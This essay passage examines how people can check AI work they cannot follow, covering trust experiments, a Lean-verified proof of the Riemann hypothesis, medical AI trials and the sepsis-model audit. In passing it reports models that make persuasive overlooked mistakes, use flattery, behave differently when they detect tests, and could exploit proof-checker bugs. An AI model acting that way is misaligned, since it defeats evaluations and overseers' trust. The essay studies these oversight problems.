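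Training can also make a general system's mistakes more persuasive. A model trained on human approval can develop a tendency to make mistakes that people overlook, whereas a mammography AI has no such tendency because it learns from biopsies and follow-up. Khan's experiments with AI judges showed that selecting a single adviser for persuasiveness is dangerous. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success when an AI or a person tried to change someone's answer.

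Jones's experiments also show that people are much better at telling a good assistant from a bad one when they learn the right answers. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they trusted the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time, so they had not learned to distrust the bad assistant.

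Medicine provides feedback more often than many other fields, but that feedback does not always show whether a decision was right. The physicians in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues saw whether each patient recovered, but they did not discover that the AI's labels were meaningless. A patient can recover even after the wrong treatment. Jones's participants, by contrast, learned directly whether an answer was right. An overseer of a general AI system may get neither kind of feedback, for example after approving a long-term business plan.

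Some medical questions have no firm answer either. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses a blood cancer whose diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of a bone marrow sample. Experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count. Partial knowledge can still help in such cases. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking narrow specialists to rule out wrong answers when they cannot supply the right one. For example, a cardiologist might be sure that the heart is not causing a patient's symptoms without knowing what is.

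It is also harder to test how well people catch the mistakes of general AI systems. A hospital can test its staff by planting known errors because a mammography AI behaves the same way in a test as it does in the clinic. Bengio and colleagues report that general models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaved better when it recognised a test, it would make fewer or different mistakes there, and the share that people caught might not be the same in ordinary use.

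### Where general AI is easier to check

General systems also allow some checks that a hospital can rarely make with a narrow image reader. An overseer can question the system, ask for evidence against its answer, or tell it to find sources without giving a conclusion. The system's explanations may leave out what influenced its answer, but the overseer can open the sources and check them directly. Jain's raters benefited from this kind of help, at least until they became more practised.

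The overseer can also run the system repeatedly on the same input. Jain's team ran its fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. This measure was good enough to find the sentences on which people were more accurate than the AI.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes only the mistakes that vary from one run to the next. In Xu's study, the model's stated confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, even when averaged over as many as 20 attempts. To catch a mistake that the model makes every time, people need evidence from outside the model, such as the result of running code it wrote.

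## Checking results when people cannot follow the reasoning

People can test a program that an AI wrote by running it, without judging the AI's reasoning. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof, a trial can measure how often a system is right, and an audit can compare a system's outputs with what later happened to thousands of people. All of these tests still need human experts, but not to review each step of the reasoning.

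### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody yet understood it.

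Each step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program called the kernel tests whether each step obeys them. This is far easier than finding the steps, just as checking a path drawn through Fok and Weld's maze is easier than finding one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker went through the whole proof in just over three minutes on a powerful computer.

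However, a checker establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement it comes with. A person has to decide whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement concerns the zeta function ζ, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to every complex number *s* except 1. In ordinary notation, the Lean version reads:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not 1 or a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½

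Alpöge also proved similar results for related functions. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a person needs to read about twenty lines to trust all the results. Those lines rely on definitions in Mathlib, but specialists had already vetted the definition of the hypothesis itself.

Even a one-line formal statement can contain a mistake. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that the first version of their statement of the Riemann hypothesis left out the condition that *s* is not 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so the definition supplies an arbitrary number. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the omission. It was harmless because the arbitrary number is about −0.98. If the number had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

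A false statement cannot have a valid proof. A true statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because the checker would accept its proof. That mistake was unlikely here. Mathlib's definition existed before the proof, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to fit, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the definition exactly.

Other theorems leave people much more to read. Buzzard gives examples in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions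 of the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern.

Readers can also be misled without anyone making a false claim. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who saw the code and looked no further could easily have assumed so.

### Who checks the checker

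People also have to trust the program that checks the proof, because a flaw in it could let a false proof through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in software, including the kernel that checks proofs in Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran several checkers, written in different programming languages. They used an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, the hope is that a bug in one checker will be absent from the others. It is risky to rely on that alone, because programmers who worked separately in Knight and Leveson's experiment still made some of the same mistakes.

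Two of the checkers have a stronger guarantee, a formal proof that their method cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, so the same family of AI models helped produce both the theorem and one of the checks. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers also accepted the theorem's proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

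On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version they had shortened with Claude to about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks of both versions on computers at the University of Waterloo, where six kernels accepted the shorter one. Rubinstein is also using AI to help write a guide for human readers. Its 22 November draft is 265 pages long and still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

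Mathematicians can therefore know that the theorem is true long before they understand why. Reading the statement requires knowledge of number theory and Lean, but not the ability to find or follow the proof.

### Measuring an AI that screens eyes

Doctors cannot write most of their questions as theorems, but researchers can measure how often a system answers them correctly. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early.

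The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, where existing staff photographed their retinas after four hours of training. The developers locked the software beforehand, so it could not change during the trial. A specialist centre in Wisconsin determined the correct answers by grading photographs that covered more of the retina and were taken by certified photographers.

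For the 819 people with complete results, the AI had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, both above the minimums the researchers had set in advance. The FDA then authorised IDx-DR, the first AI in any field of medicine that it allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The trial depended on people who could read retinas very well, although nobody had to follow the AI's reasoning. If those people lost their skill because AI did all the routine reading, researchers would struggle to establish the right answers for the next trial.

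The headline numbers are also somewhat uncertain. A nearly identical version of the AI had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, so the laboratory result overstated how well it would perform in ordinary clinics. Another 40 participants had no complete grading from the Wisconsin centre. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The AI flagged 37 of the 38 people who had a sight-threatening form of the disease that the centre could see in photographs, but with so few people, the confidence interval ran from 86.2% to 99.9%.

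IDx-DR also looks for only one kind of disease. It did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The researchers had not designed the trial to test this, but a specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the enlarged cups.

### Autonomous reading in 2026

Eight years later, autonomous eye screening is established but not routine. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, by its maker's count, and that the maker, not the clinician, accepts liability for it. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an American analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials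 of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients.

Breast screening has now taken a similar step. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara won European clearance for an AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. The clearance goes further than the MASAI trial, in which a radiologist read every examination.

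According to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026), Vara estimates that about 97% of screening examinations turn out normal. That figure can be used to estimate how much work such a system might save, but it doesn't measure safety, because a system that cleared every woman would also be right about 97% of the time.

The company Aidoc is developing an AI that would write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Such a system would be harder to test than one that looks for a single disease, because some of the findings are presumably too rare to test in a trial of ordinary size.

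### Whether AI should act alone

The best argument for autonomous eye screening is that many patients would otherwise have no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye checks. If those who attend are no more likely to have the disease than those who don't, even a perfect specialist would find fewer than half of the cases. An AI in a clinic that patients already visit could find more, despite missing about one case in eight. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

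Where clinicians already read every image, the argument depends on what their reading adds. Suppose an AI clears 5,000 of 10,000 mammograms, and two of the women it clears have cancer. If a radiologist read all 5,000 and caught 39% of the AI's misses, as the Nottingham readers did, they would find less than one of the two cancers on average. If the radiologist wrongly recalled 1% of the healthy women, about 50 would have unnecessary tests. The hospital might find more cancers by giving the radiologist extra time for the difficult mammograms.

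These systems also leave people the work they seem to do best, which is checking the AI's positive findings. Both the eye-screening AI and Vara's act alone only when they find nothing, and clinicians still examine the patients the AI refers. Sossavi's second readers were good at removing an AI's false alarms but did little to make up for its misses.

The main argument against autonomy is that the AI may not keep working as well as it did in the trial. Suppose the hospital replaces its X-ray machine, and the AI now clears 20 women with cancer instead of two. A radiologist reading every mammogram would find about eight of those cancers, and that many misses by the AI might lead the hospital to investigate. Without a radiologist, the hospital would learn of the cancers only when the women developed symptoms or came to a later screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes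 the related point that removing the clinician speeds up the work but ends continual feedback.

Random spot checks would not replace much of that feedback. If a radiologist read 5% of the cleared mammograms, those 250 images would contain only one of the 20 cancers on average. Running the AI on the same set of mammograms from past cancer cases after every update would be more informative, and it would take little work because nobody has to read the images again. This could reveal a fault in new software, but not a problem caused by the new X-ray machine.

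The case for letting an AI work autonomously is therefore stronger for patients whom nobody would otherwise examine than for mammograms that radiologists already read. In breast screening, the case depends on how quickly the hospital would notice a change.

### What an audit found that doctors could not see

In 2021, Wong and colleagues published the audit of the Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital warning system described earlier. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and Sánchez reports its AUC as 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

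A doctor who saw one alert at a time could not have worked this out. If 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model would raise a correct alert for 23 of them and miss 47. About 88% of its alerts were false, so it would also raise about 170 false ones, and roughly one alert in eight would be correct. A model that caught 56 of the 70 could also have one correct alert in eight. Doctors would see more alerts from it but the same mix, so the alerts alone would not tell them which model missed most of the sepsis.

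To estimate the share of sepsis cases the model misses, a doctor would have to list every patient who developed sepsis and check whether the model had raised an alert. Even then, one doctor would have too few patients for a reliable estimate. If the model catches a third of cases, about one in five doctors with 10 sepsis patients each would find that it had caught at least half. Patients also move between wards, so the doctor who diagnoses sepsis may not know whether the model raised an earlier alert elsewhere.

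An audit doesn't require anyone to judge single alerts, but it does require other skilled work. Clinicians have to define sepsis in a way that analysts can apply to thousands of records, and analysts have to use the scores the model gave before the diagnosis. The alerts can also change the outcomes that the audit measures. If a correct alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert will look false in the records. A hospital can avoid this by first running the model without showing staff its scores. Somebody also needs the authority to switch the model off if the results are bad.

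### Where checking results does not work

Many tasks have no agreed definition of success. Mathematicians can write the Riemann hypothesis in one line, but nobody can do the same for good medical advice or a wise policy. People must instead choose something measurable to stand in for what they want, and they can choose badly. The program in Obermeyer's audit used spending to estimate how ill patients were. A test of how well it predicted spending could have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was using spending to measure illness. Noticing that mistake takes knowledge of patients and health care as well as statistics.

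Some outcomes take so long to measure that a company may have replaced the software by the time the results are in. The MASAI researchers had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed, and Sánchez notes that two major trials of AI in colonoscopy did not measure bowel cancer or deaths from it. Abràmoff and colleagues tested a locked version, so their trial is weaker evidence about any later version.

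Rare disasters are especially hard to rule out. If a system handles *n* independent cases without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. To show that an AI agent causes serious damage in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about 300,000 tasks without serious damage. For the worst disasters, even a single failure in testing would be unacceptable. Approval schemes are meant to block disastrous actions before they happen, but they rely on the overseer to recognise them.

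Finally, conditions in use may differ from those in the test. A model that detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them could pass a trial at one hospital and fail on untreated patients at another. General AI models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Measuring results in ordinary use helps with both problems, but by then the system's mistakes affect real people.

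A formal proof avoids this last difficulty because the checker examines the proof itself, not a sample of the system's earlier work. An AI that behaved well only during tests would still have to produce a valid proof. It could mislead people only by exploiting a flaw in the checker or proving a statement they had misread.
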